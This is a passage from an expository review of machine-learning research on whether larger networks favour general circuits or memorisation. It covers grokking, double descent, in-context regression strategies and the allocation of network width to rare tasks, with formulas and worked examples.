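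However, they inferred this from final test accuracy and did not measure the efficiency of either circuit at different widths. Wider networks may instead find the generalising circuit sooner. Varma and colleagues report that the time to grok rises extremely steeply as the dataset shrinks. A network that learns faster would therefore generalise on a smaller dataset before the experiment ends, even if the circuits' relative efficiency were the same at every width. This is a serious worry because one of their own networks, of width 128, generalised perfectly from 1,532 pairs, which fits the trend with width, but took about 18 million epochs. Ungrokking experiments at several widths could separate the two explanations, because they start with networks that have already learned the generalising circuit and don't need time to find it.

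Huang, Hu and colleagues also measured how many random answers networks could memorise, and this number rose with width. Together the two thresholds give four outcomes:

| Size of the training set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than the network can memorise | The network memorises part of the data, then generalises to some extent ("progression") |
| Within its memory but below the critical size | The network memorises and never generalises |
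| Within its memory and close to the critical size | The network memorises, then partly generalises |
| Within its memory and above the critical size | The network memorises, then generalises (grokking) |

As a result, growing a network can first reduce generalisation and then restore it. With 2,600 training pairs, test accuracy rose with width in the smallest networks, dropped to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then began to recover. The smallest networks could not store all the pairs, so they could only lower their loss further by learning some of the rule. The middle ones could store every pair and were below their critical size. With 3,000 pairs the dip was shallower and covered widths 28 to 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 there was no dip. On a harder task, $(a+b)^2$ instead of $a+b$, accuracy fell to zero at width 24 even with 3,000 pairs. At least for small datasets, then, there are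 two crossover points in network size.

This pattern of improvement, decline and renewed improvement is an example of double descent, which researchers have also observed in image classifiers. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured the complexity of these classifiers separately on their training images and on new ones, and found that bigger networks did not necessarily compute more complex functions on the new images. This finding helps explain why test performance can recover, but it doesn't identify the circuits responsible.

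Only one of these studies varied the size of networks trained on language, and its result suggests the opposite. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They varied the number of layers and the width, from 16 to 256, and trained each network on different fractions of the reviews. Larger networks needed a larger fraction to do well, and average accuracy over all the fractions fell as the networks grew.

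The disagreement could have several causes, and neither group tested for them. To produce grokking on reviews at all, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay. By their own estimate, the time to generalise is then

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w^*)}{\gamma}$$

where $w_0$ is the norm at the start, $w^*$ is the norm of the generalising solution and $\gamma$ is the rate of decay. A larger network starts with a larger norm. Unless the norm of its solution grows by the same factor, it needs more steps, and if it doesn't get them it will look as though it needed more data. The task is also different. Film reviews don't follow an exact rule (the network they studied most closely levelled off at about 87% accuracy), and a general circuit for judging them may consist of a very large number of cues about words and phrases. The 300 units for a general circuit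 in the 100-task illustration might be a fair picture of modular addition and a poor one of sentiment.

Morris and colleagues' language models began to generalise only when their capacity was full, which seems to support Zhu and colleagues. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model ten times as large would need roughly ten times as much data to reach that point. This threshold is where a network runs out of capacity, which Huang, Hu and colleagues also found to rise with size, and Morris and colleagues don't describe it as a critical dataset size that rises with the model. The critical size of Varma and colleagues is a different threshold, which concerns networks that still have room for both kinds of circuit. One threshold can rise with model size while the other falls, as seems to happen on modular addition.

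### A rule competing with facts that have no rule

The experiments so far gave each network one task. Huang, Hu and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 modular additions together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions whose answers were random, so the networks could only memorise them. A symbol in the input marked each problem as addition or subtraction. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large as a network that could learn addition as its only task. The number of subtractions made little difference to the size needed.

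They argue that the random facts keep the memorising circuits in place, because no rule can replace them, and that only a network with far more capacity than the data require has spare parameters for the addition rule. In a further experiment, they gave each task its own parameters, and the rule then appeared in smaller networks. This suggests that interference between the tasks was part of the problem, along with limited capacity.

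This result is the strongest evidence among the grokking results that expressivity helps general circuits, since language models also have to store many arbitrary facts while they learn rules. But the figure of 1,570 is rough, because Huang, Hu and colleagues increased depth and width together, from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024, and reported the best of three runs for each configuration. The experiment also shows only that the rule needs a large network in these conditions, not what share of that network the rule takes up.

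### Network size in place of training time

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that making a network larger has much the same effect as training it for longer. They describe a network as a set of patterns, each of which classifies some of the examples. The probability that pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly after time $t$ is

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}$$

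Here $\gamma_i$ is the pattern's maximum performance, $\alpha_i$ is how fast it develops and $b_i$ is when it develops fastest. Davies and colleagues use three patterns: a quick heuristic that generalises well, a somewhat slower pattern that overfits, and a slow one that generalises well and that training eventually favours. An example of a quick heuristic comes from modular division, where networks learn early on that zero divided by anything is zero, a correct general rule that covers very few cases. By changing only the maximum performance of the heuristic and the slowest pattern, they could turn a double-descent curve into a grokking curve.

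Davies and colleagues claim that the same curves appear if $t$ stands for the number of parameters. To test this, they trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97, for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss first fell, then rose sharply around the width at which networks could fit the training set, and then fell again. At some widths the networks had memorised the data and did badly on new pairs, while wider ones had also generalised. They call this model-wise grokking.

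If the claim holds, a larger network is further along the same path, and the general circuit benefits because it develops last. But Huang, Hu and colleagues explain a similar curve, which also falls, rises and falls again, through capacity and efficiency instead of learning speed. They also distinguish the two stages of generalisation by parameter norm, which rose as their networks generalised in progression but fell in grokking.

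Song and Ye tested this more directly by timing memorising and generalising separately. With a modulus of 113 and half of all pairs used for training, memorising every answer takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the capacity they measured. Some networks well above that size generalised without delay, which conflicts with the four outcomes in the table, since those imply that any network with enough room memorises before it generalises. Delayed generalisation began near the network size at which memorising and generalising took equally long, although on average it began about 32% below that size.

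They also fitted curves to the two times. Generalisation time fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters, $P$. Memorisation time was

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx B e^{\gamma f}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. As the network grows, $f$ approaches zero and memorisation time levels off at $B$, about three epochs, while the fitted generalisation time continues to fall. The curves therefore cross twice. With their coefficients and a modulus of 113, the crossings come at roughly 240,000 and 5 million parameters (a calculation from the fits, which are approximate). Memorising is faster only between the two. For larger moduli, and so larger datasets, the gap between the crossings narrows, and the fits predict that it closes at a modulus of about 168. Song and Ye then trained networks on larger moduli to check. Networks of some sizes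 still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but at 193, 197 and 199 no size did so in all ten runs.

If these curves hold beyond small transformers and modular division, memorising comes first only in a middle range of sizes, and with enough data it doesn't come first at any size. The curves show only speed, and Song and Ye warn that their time for generalising includes any memorising along the way. Their tests of depth were inconclusive, so "larger" here means wider.

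### Reinforcement from many examples

Efficiency describes which circuit takes less to maintain, but it does not explain how training builds a general circuit when memorised answers already fit the data. In an early discussion of grokking, Quintin Pope proposed that gradient descent strengthens a circuit when the circuit helps with the current example, so a circuit that helps with many examples gets strengthened more often.

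In a training set of 1,000 examples, a circuit that stores one answer gets one useful update per pass. The other 999 updates may damage it, because they change the weights to fit other examples. A circuit that answers all 1,000 gets a useful update from every example. Pope expected memorising circuits to form first, because they are easier to find, but to last less well. He thought they would merge into slightly more general circuits, which would merge in turn until one circuit covered the whole task. He also thought that weight decay and randomness in training help this process by weakening narrow circuits faster than general ones.

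Pope used "general" to mean only that a circuit gives correct answers on many training examples. A circuit that memorises two answers is more general in this sense than a circuit that memorises one, even if neither works on new inputs. His argument therefore supports a preference for circuits that cover many training examples, and these generalise to new inputs only if the easiest way to cover more examples is to compute the actual rule. Pope said he had not tested the idea. He suggested measuring how much each neuron contributes to each prediction during training, to see whether a few neurons come to matter for more and more predictions.

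Rohin Shah, who later worked on circuit efficiency with Varma and colleagues, had a different explanation. He argued that memorising takes a complicated function with many parameters, and that only one example reinforces each stored answer, so a network that memorises might only reach a probability of 0.95 for the right answer. The general rule is simpler, and training can easily raise that probability to 0.99. This is close to the later idea of efficiency. Shah agreed that shallow circuits probably combine into general ones in most networks, and thought this would explain their smooth learning curves, but he doubted that it explained grokking. Modular arithmetic may have only two solutions, memorising and the true rule, with nothing useful in between. If so, a network can't get from one to the other by merging circuits in small steps.

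The discussion left neither explanation well supported. Shah suggested that if his was right, raising the learning rate once grokking had begun should speed it up. In one test, a fiftyfold increase did speed up generalisation, but with a tenfold increase the network never fully generalised. Other tasks gave equally confusing results, and Shah gave up the prediction. More recently, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that when different examples push a large language model's weights in a shared direction, the model learns a shared solution that generalises. This is similar to Pope's idea. They report that it helps explain how circuits emerge.

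### Two small circuits or one large one

Pope's argument applies once a circuit answers examples correctly. A half-built circuit may not answer any correctly, and then nothing reinforces it. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up of research from summer 2023, argues that this puts large circuits at a serious disadvantage. It compares two circuits that each need ten parameters set correctly, and that each reduce the loss independently, with a single circuit that reaches the same loss but does nothing until all 20 of its parameters are right. The two solutions are equally complex, but the one made of two small circuits is much easier to find.

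Suppose, for simplicity, that each parameter has two possible settings and that training guesses at random. Finding a circuit of ten parameters takes about 1,000 guesses, so finding two separately takes about 2,000, while finding a single circuit of 20 parameters takes about a million. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, and the write-up notes that how easily training finds a circuit also depends on the shape of the loss around it. But the gap is so large that a single circuit could be considerably simpler than the pair and still be harder to find. For example, one with 15 parameters would take about 33,000 guesses. The write-up therefore predicts that networks consist of many shallow circuits and heuristics working together, whereas a theory based on simplicity alone would predict one elegant algorithm.

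It also predicts that if a task has two solutions of similar complexity, a network will learn at least part of both. To test this, the researchers made images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. Each digit and each pattern had a label from 0 to 9, and the two labels in an image always matched, so a network could classify the image using either the digit or the pattern. Recognising the digits meant learning their shapes, while the patterns had to be memorised. The researchers made the two tasks about equally complex, with each depending on roughly 100 directions in the space of weights.

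The network learned the pattern circuit and the digit circuit at similar rates, and the digit circuit seemed somewhat more stable. The researchers then shifted the weights in a direction that disabled the pattern circuit and left the digit circuit intact. The network still read digits as well as before, but its loss on the combined images rose.

This surprised them, as they had expected the second circuit to be redundant. They explain this with a calculation. Suppose each circuit gives the right label a probability of 1 for 90% of images and gives all ten labels equal probability for the rest. Its loss is then $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23. If the two circuits fail on unrelated sets of images, both fail on only 1% of images, and the loss with both is about 0.023. A network with one good circuit can therefore still cut its loss by a factor of ten by learning another.

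The experiment shows that a general circuit and a memorising one can coexist, and gives a reason why training would build both. It does not test the main argument. The two solutions were about the same size, and there is no reason to think either was indivisible, so neither is comparable to the 20-parameter circuit.

Modular addition, which the researchers also studied, complicates the argument. The rule is a sum over several frequencies, and the write-up treats each frequency as a small circuit that provides some of the information about the answer. So this general solution comes in pieces that training can find separately. The pieces often formed in pairs or threes, though, rather than one at a time as a purely greedy search would predict.

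### What the two arguments imply for a larger network

Neither argument includes a prediction about network size, and Pope and the low-hanging-fruit researchers do not draw the inferences that follow.

By Pope's count, a rule that covers 1,000 examples gets 1,000 times as many useful updates as a single stored answer, whatever the width of the network. But in a larger network, different circuits share fewer weights, so other updates would do less damage to a stored answer, and it would survive longer between its own updates. That reduces one of the disadvantages of specialised circuits, and suggests that the pressure to merge them weakens as networks grow.

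Another argument from the same discussion supports the opposite conclusion. A critic argued that replacing one algorithm with another usually means passing through a stage that works worse than either, just as a metal can stay stuck as many small crystals even though one large crystal would have lower energy. The reply was that a network can hold both algorithms at once and gradually shift its output from the first to the second, if it is large enough to keep their parameters separate. On this view, a larger network can switch to a general circuit more easily once it has one, but there may be little pressure to switch unless weight decay or something similar penalises keeping both.

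The low-hanging-fruit argument suggests that a larger network would collect more small circuits. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* says that when a network runs out of free parameters, new circuits may overwrite old ones. A network with more room could keep both, and each small circuit it kept would leave less loss for a large general circuit to remove. A wider network might also find useful circuits sooner, because it has more places where one could start to form. In the guessing example, a network that tried 100 guesses at a time would find the 20-parameter circuit 100 times sooner, but it would also find the small circuits 100 times sooner, so it would still find the small ones first.

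A network can have more small circuits without having more specialised ones, though. In modular addition, for example, each frequency circuit is small but works on every pair of numbers. If the argument is right, training favours circuits that can be built in small steps, so whether a larger network ends up more general depends on how often general procedures can be built that way.

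## Stored tasks or a general rule in in-context regression

A network trained on modular addition has one task, and it can either learn the general rule or memorise individual answers. A network trained on many related tasks can memorise whole tasks or learn a general rule that covers them. Researchers study which of these a network does through in-context learning, in which the network works out what to do from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights.

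### Two strategies for the same prompt

In in-context regression, each task is a hidden list of numbers, $w$. The prompt contains pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a random list of the same length and

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The transformer receives some $(x, y)$ pairs and a new $x$, and has to predict the new $y$. Every prompt has fresh values of $x$ and fresh noise, so memorising prompts doesn't help. But all the training prompts come from a fixed set of tasks, which the network can store.

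A network with stored tasks can compare the pairs in the prompt with each stored $w$. The best version of this strategy predicts with an average of the stored tasks, weighted heavily towards those that fit the pairs. The general alternative is ridge regression, a standard method that calculates an estimate of $w$ from the pairs alone:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs in the prompt, $y$ holds the outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in the formula.

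Suppose each task is a single slope, the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 4, and a prompt comes from a task with a slope of 2. With enough pairs, the stored-task strategy settles on the nearer slope, 1, and predicts 3 for $x = 3$. Ridge regression predicts about 6, which is correct. If the prompt comes from the task with a slope of 4, both strategies eventually predict about 12, but the stored-task strategy needs fewer pairs because it only has to distinguish two slopes. Performance on unseen tasks therefore shows which strategy a network uses. The stored-task strategy gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so it is surprising that networks ever learn the general rule.

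Ridge regression is general in a narrow sense, since it works on new tasks only if they are of the same kind. The stored-task strategy is specialised in that it fails on tasks outside the stored set, but it is less specialised than a separate circuit for each task would be, because one procedure compares the prompt with all the stored tasks.

### How many training tasks the general rule needs

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with eight layers and a width of 128 on regression tasks, each defined by eight numbers. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the stored-task strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

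A large enough store of tasks would also cover most new tasks fairly well, so better performance on new tasks doesn't prove that the strategy changed. But the transformers did much better on new tasks than the ideal stored-task strategy would have done with the same training tasks. They also beat a version of that strategy that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount, so imprecise memory can't explain the result either.

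Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more prompts per task without adding tasks. The extra training moved the networks towards the stored-task strategy when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above, even though stored tasks would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of the tasks doubled, from 8 numbers to 16 and then to 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with task length.

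*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces this split in a simplified mathematical model. The loss on test prompts rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

### A formula for the balance between the strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derived a formula for which strategy a transformer will use. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. In all three, the networks moved between a stored-task strategy and a general one. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a weighing of evidence between the two:

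$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

The terms are:

- $D$, the task diversity, which is the number of training tasks;
- $N$, the amount of training, in steps;
- $\Delta L(D)$, the fit to the data, measured as the average loss of the general rule on training tasks minus that of the stored-task strategy;
- $K_M(D)$ and $K_G$, the complexity in bits of the stored-task strategy and of the general rule;
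- $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, which set how much the network learns from further training;
- $\beta$, which sets how strongly complexity counts against a strategy.

The first term is the evidence for stored tasks. An ideal learner would gain $\Delta L$ of evidence from every prompt. Real networks learn less efficiently, and their loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of training, so the formula replaces $N$ with the smaller $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. The second term penalises complexity, on the assumption that training is less likely to produce a strategy with a longer description. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each description's length by compressing the strategy's code together with any data it needs. The stored-task strategy needs a table of tasks, so its complexity grows with $D$.

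The network's prediction is then a mixture of the two strategies, with stored tasks getting a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

The network follows the general rule when $\eta$ is well below zero and relies on stored tasks when $\eta$ is well above zero.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose that the general rule takes 10,000 bits and that the stored-task strategy takes the same plus 250 bits per task. With 50 tasks, it takes 22,500 bits. Let $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\Delta L = 0.1$. The complexity penalty is

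$$\ln 2 \times (\sqrt{22{,}500} - \sqrt{10{,}000}) = \ln 2 \times 50 \approx 34.7$$

After 40,000 steps, the evidence term is $0.1 \times \sqrt{40{,}000} = 20$, so $\eta$ is about $-15$ and the network follows the general rule almost completely. The two terms are equal after about 120,000 steps. The share of stored tasks rises from about 18% at 110,000 steps to more than 99% by 160,000, so the formula predicts a fairly abrupt switch from the general rule to stored tasks.

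Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the amount of training at which the switch happens:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With 120 tasks instead of 50, the penalty doubles to 69.3. The advantage of stored tasks also shrinks as the set gets larger, because the general rule does nearly as well on those tasks. If $\Delta L$ falls to 0.05, the switch comes after about 1.9 million steps, so 2.4 times as many tasks require 16 times as much training. After 500,000 steps, the network trained on 50 tasks would use stored tasks and the one trained on 120 would use the general rule, which would look like a fixed threshold between 50 and 120 tasks. On this account, the crossover point depends on the length of training, which the relative efficiency $R$ does not include.

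### How well the formula predicts trained networks

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of setting, prompt length, task size and network width, with 11 training runs for each. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to each combination, using 80% of the measurements and holding back the rest. In regression, the formula's predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the agreement score was 0.92 for classification. The predicted share of stored tasks correlated at 0.98 or more with where the network's outputs lay between the two strategies.

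This is a very good fit for three free parameters, but the formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, before the network resembles either strategy. In three of the classification conditions, compression gave the two strategies about the same complexity when there were few tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code size of the general rule by five to get good predictions. Compressed code size is also a rough measure of how hard an operation is for a transformer, because some operations that need long code may be easy for it.

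The formula also describes outputs, and two networks could produce the same mixture of outputs with different circuits. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the circuits in a related setting. Their tasks were Markov chains, which generate a sequence by choosing each state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state before it. The general strategy is to count which states have followed the current one earlier in the prompt. The specialised strategy is to recognise the chain and retrieve its stored probabilities.

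Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. The general circuit searches the prompt for earlier occurrences of the current state, while the specialised circuit averages information from the whole prompt into a "task vector" that identifies the chain. When they replaced the task vector from one chain's prompt with the vector from another's, the network's predictions followed the second chain. So at least in this setting, the choice of strategy is also a choice between a general circuit and a specialised one.

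### Wider and deeper networks

Wurgaft and colleagues varied network size only through the width of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that processes each position in the prompt separately. They trained networks with MLP widths of 32, 256 and 512, kept the rest of the network at a width of 64, and report no test of depth. Networks with wider MLPs relied more on stored tasks, and did so over a larger range of task diversities.

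The formula accounts for this with a smaller $\beta$, which lowers the penalty for complexity. In the 50-task example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.45 cuts the penalty from 34.7 to 19.3 and moves the switch to stored tasks from 120,000 steps to about 37,000. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the penalty may generally be smaller in larger models. But they fitted $\beta$ separately at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width but does not predict it. They also report that $\beta$ falls exponentially with width, which is hard to establish from three widths.

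Raventós and colleagues had found that adding either width or depth to a small transformer, with four layers and a width of 64, raised the number of tasks needed for it to learn the general rule. In their main network, adding width made no difference. They think the small network's capacity limited how many tasks it could store, while the main network already had enough. Weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed but also made the predictions worse.

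The small network's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the main network's. The main network was twice as deep and twice as wide, so its layers had about eight times as many weights. Over this range, then, the number of training tasks had to grow about as fast as the network for the general rule to still be favoured over stored tasks. But this compares only two networks, and widening the main one had no effect, which suggests that the pattern doesn't continue.

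*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of training tasks and how similar they were to one another, and measured the spread of the tasks as an angle. Networks began to solve tasks very unlike the training ones at a spread of about 120 degrees, regardless of how many layers they had.

Huang, Hu and colleagues found that wider networks needed less data to generalise on modular addition, the opposite of the effect of width here. This may be because the addition rule gets every training example right, so memorising has no lasting advantage in training loss. In regression, stored tasks always give a lower training loss than the general rule, and a larger network can store more of them. If this explanation is right, the effect of expressivity depends on how well the general rule fits the training data.

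The kind of learner may matter as well as its size. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, which works with fixed features, with one that learns its own. With more training tasks, both got better at new tasks relative to old ones. The kernel learner lost accuracy on its training tasks, while the feature learner mostly just improved on new ones. Learning features seems to allow generality with less loss of accuracy on training tasks here, but the comparison doesn't show what happens as either learner grows.

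### A general rule that appears and then fades

In-context learning often reverses the order seen in grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later. When the number of training tasks was below their threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw networks approach ridge regression, the general rule, early in training and then move away from it. The time before networks turned away grew as the number of tasks raised to a power of about 0.47, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. In experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, the time until a network was closer to stored tasks than to the general rule grew much faster, more than in proportion to the number of tasks.

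*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found the same fading in classification, where a network can either store each class's label in its weights or copy it from the prompt. Depth had no consistent effect. A network with 18 layers reached a lower peak of in-context learning than one with 12, and performance declined at a similar rate whatever the depth. Adding classes slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

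*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a strategy that does better on the training data, but may be more complex, slowly replacing the one that works on new tasks. This is the usual explanation, and it is built into the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) complicates this account. In its experiments, the strategy that remained at the end combined stored information with information from the prompt, and its development helped the temporary in-context strategy to appear. A model in which the two strategies only compete would leave out this effect.

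Researchers disagree about whether the general rule can last indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues claimed that it does above the threshold, and they saw no reversal in their small network after two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues reject the claim. Their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks got closer to both strategies during training but approached the stored-task strategy faster, which suggests that it would eventually take over. However, the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' small network was about 2,900 tasks, with noisier data and shorter prompts than Wurgaft and colleagues used, so 256 and 512 tasks may be too few to test the claim.

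Gibson and colleagues found evidence for two thresholds, which could reconcile the two positions. The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on how quickly the network learns each solution. Storing more chains takes longer, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. Below 94 chains, the network starts storing them before the general circuit can form. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit, and rose tenfold when they made storage easier by telling the network which chain each prompt came from.

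Between the two thresholds, the general circuit appears first and is later replaced by stored chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate the upper threshold at about 7,000 chains, beyond which the network shouldn't be able to store them well enough to replace the general circuit. They extrapolated this figure from how quickly the general circuit's fading slowed as they added chains, because the training loss was still falling slowly when they stopped. A second method gave about 5,000.

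They built a simplified version of the circuit that stores chains and varied its parts, but didn't test how the upper threshold changes with the size of the full transformer. The number of chains at which storing lost its advantage grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. It fell tenfold when they removed a layer from the part that turns the task vector into a prediction, while adding a layer to the part that builds the vector made almost no difference. A more expressive storing circuit can therefore keep its advantage over the general rule up to a much higher task diversity. But the simplified network couldn't form the usual general circuit, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger transformer would also improve that circuit.

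The same experiment also included a case in which expressivity helped generality. The storing circuit itself learned to predict new chains almost as well as possible when it was trained on a large number of chains and its task vector had about 100 numbers or more, enough to hold all the probabilities of a ten-state chain. When there were few training chains, it still stored them, even though it had room for the general method.

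## Common and rare tasks competing for network width

In the regression experiments, networks saw all their training tasks equally often. In ordinary text, some tasks come up constantly and others almost never, and a language model has to learn them all with the same neurons. *Why Larger Models Learn More* derives a rule for which parts of which tasks a network of a given width will learn. Expressivity here means width, and a feature is efficient if it reduces loss a lot for each neuron it occupies.

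### Loss that more data can't remove

The argument starts from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many trained models. A common form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but the middle one stays. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a model ten times as large has about half as much of this remaining loss. Huang and colleagues conclude that the larger model can learn some part of the data that the smaller one will never learn, however long it trains.

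The formula extrapolates to amounts of data that nobody has trained on. It also describes only average loss, so it can't show how the difference between the two models is spread across tasks. The smaller model might miss some tasks completely, or it might do every task slightly worse. To find out what a small network leaves out, Huang and colleagues built a mixture of tasks in which they could calculate the answer.

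### Which features a narrow network keeps

Each input in the mixture is a list of 1,024 random numbers. There are 16 or 32 regression tasks, and each depends on a separate block of the list. A task consists of several features, meaning directions in its block that help predict the output. Learning a stronger feature removes more of the task's loss.

The network passes every input through one layer of $N$ neurons shared by all tasks. It also receives a label that identifies the task, and it uses separate output weights for each task. The network is linear, so $N$ neurons can carry at most $N$ independent features.

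The utility of feature $j$ of task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task occurs and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of the feature. Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest loss keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, and that its remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of all the others. The mathematics is the same as in principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by keeping the directions in which it varies most.

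If two tasks have frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, and the features of each have strengths of $1/j^2$ (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), then the common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, which puts it fifth on the combined list. A network of width 4 therefore learns nothing about the rare task, and one of width 5 learns its strongest feature.

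| Width | Common-task features | Rare-task features | Common-task loss remaining | Rare-task loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 100 | 82 | 18 | 1% | 3% |

The network of width 4 has enough neurons for the rare task. If it used all four for that task, it would remove 87% of the task's loss. It doesn't learn the rare task because even the fourth feature of the common task reduces the average loss by more than using that neuron for the rare task would.

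In wide networks, the rare task's share of the neurons settles at about 19%, although the task makes up only 5% of the data. This is because the common task soon runs out of strong features. If the features' strengths fell more slowly, the rare task would get a smaller share.

Changing the data can have the same effect as adding neurons. In this example, a network of width $N$ learns something about the rare task once the task's frequency exceeds $1/(N^2+1)$, which is 5.9% at width 4. Raising the frequency from 5% to 6% would therefore help the rare task as much as adding a fifth neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a target task may be more efficient than enlarging it.

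### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The utility rule describes the best network of a given width, but training might fail to find it. Huang and colleagues explain what happens during training through interference. Suppose a network has already learned the common task's $N$ strongest features, and a rare example then rotates one neuron by an angle $\theta$ towards the rare task's strongest feature. The average loss changes by

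$$\Delta L = (\mu_N - \pi_r \lambda_r)\sin^2\theta$$

where $\mu_N$ is the utility of the weakest common feature the network holds and $\pi_r\lambda_r$ is the utility of the rare one. At width 4 the bracket is $0.059 - 0.05$, so the rotation raises the average loss and later training reverses it. At width 5 the bracket is $0.038 - 0.05$, and training carries the rotation further. The critical width is the smallest $N$ at which $\mu_N$ is no greater than $\pi_r\lambda_r$. Here it is 5, as the utility rule also gives.

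How quickly the network forgets depends on how many common examples come between two rare ones. For a single neuron that two tasks compete for, Huang and colleagues calculate that after $G$ updates on the common task the neuron retains about

$$e^{-2\eta G}$$

of its small rotation towards the rare one, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, it retains 82% after 100 updates and 14% after 1,000. When they gave the two tasks two neurons instead of one, each neuron specialised in one task and the rare task survived.

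They also prove a limit on how hard the common tasks can push on the shared weights:

$$\lVert G_F \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta_F}$$

Here $G_F$ is the average gradient from the common tasks, $\mu_1$ is the utility of their strongest feature, and $\delta_F$ is the total utility of the common features that the network hasn't captured. A wider network can capture more of these features, which reduces $\delta_F$. Cutting $\delta_F$ to a quarter halves the largest possible size of $G_F$.

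The limit on gradients is only a maximum, so it is weaker evidence for the interference account than it may seem. Once a narrow network has settled on its best set of common features, the average gradient from the common tasks is zero, however much error remains on them. The gradient becomes nonzero again when a rare example changes the weights. The critical-width result covers that case, so it is stronger evidence.

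### Tests on the regression mixture

In the simplest test, each of 32 tasks had one feature and all the features were equally strong. For example, the rule then predicts that the tenth most common task needs a width of 10. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 17 widths between 1 and 64, and each task appeared at the predicted width, to within the gaps between the widths tested. The predicted thresholds also held when tasks had several features and when the researchers varied how unequal the frequencies were. When the tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted which features a network would learn, but utility still did.

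The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a press account of the work, reports that only large enough models learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the data. Longer training didn't help smaller models. After a million steps, ten times the usual number, a network's loss on the tasks it had no room for was still the same as that of a network that ignores the input.

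The theorem already applies to these linear networks, so the close match mainly confirms that ordinary training finds the solution the theorem describes. The retention experiments are more informative because they kept the frequency of the rare task fixed and changed only its timing. The researchers withheld the task for between 64 and 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch, which held roughly 400 rare examples at the longest gap. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider networks kept enough to improve from one batch to the next. Longer gaps did some harm at every width, but much more in the narrow networks.

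### Rare tasks in language models

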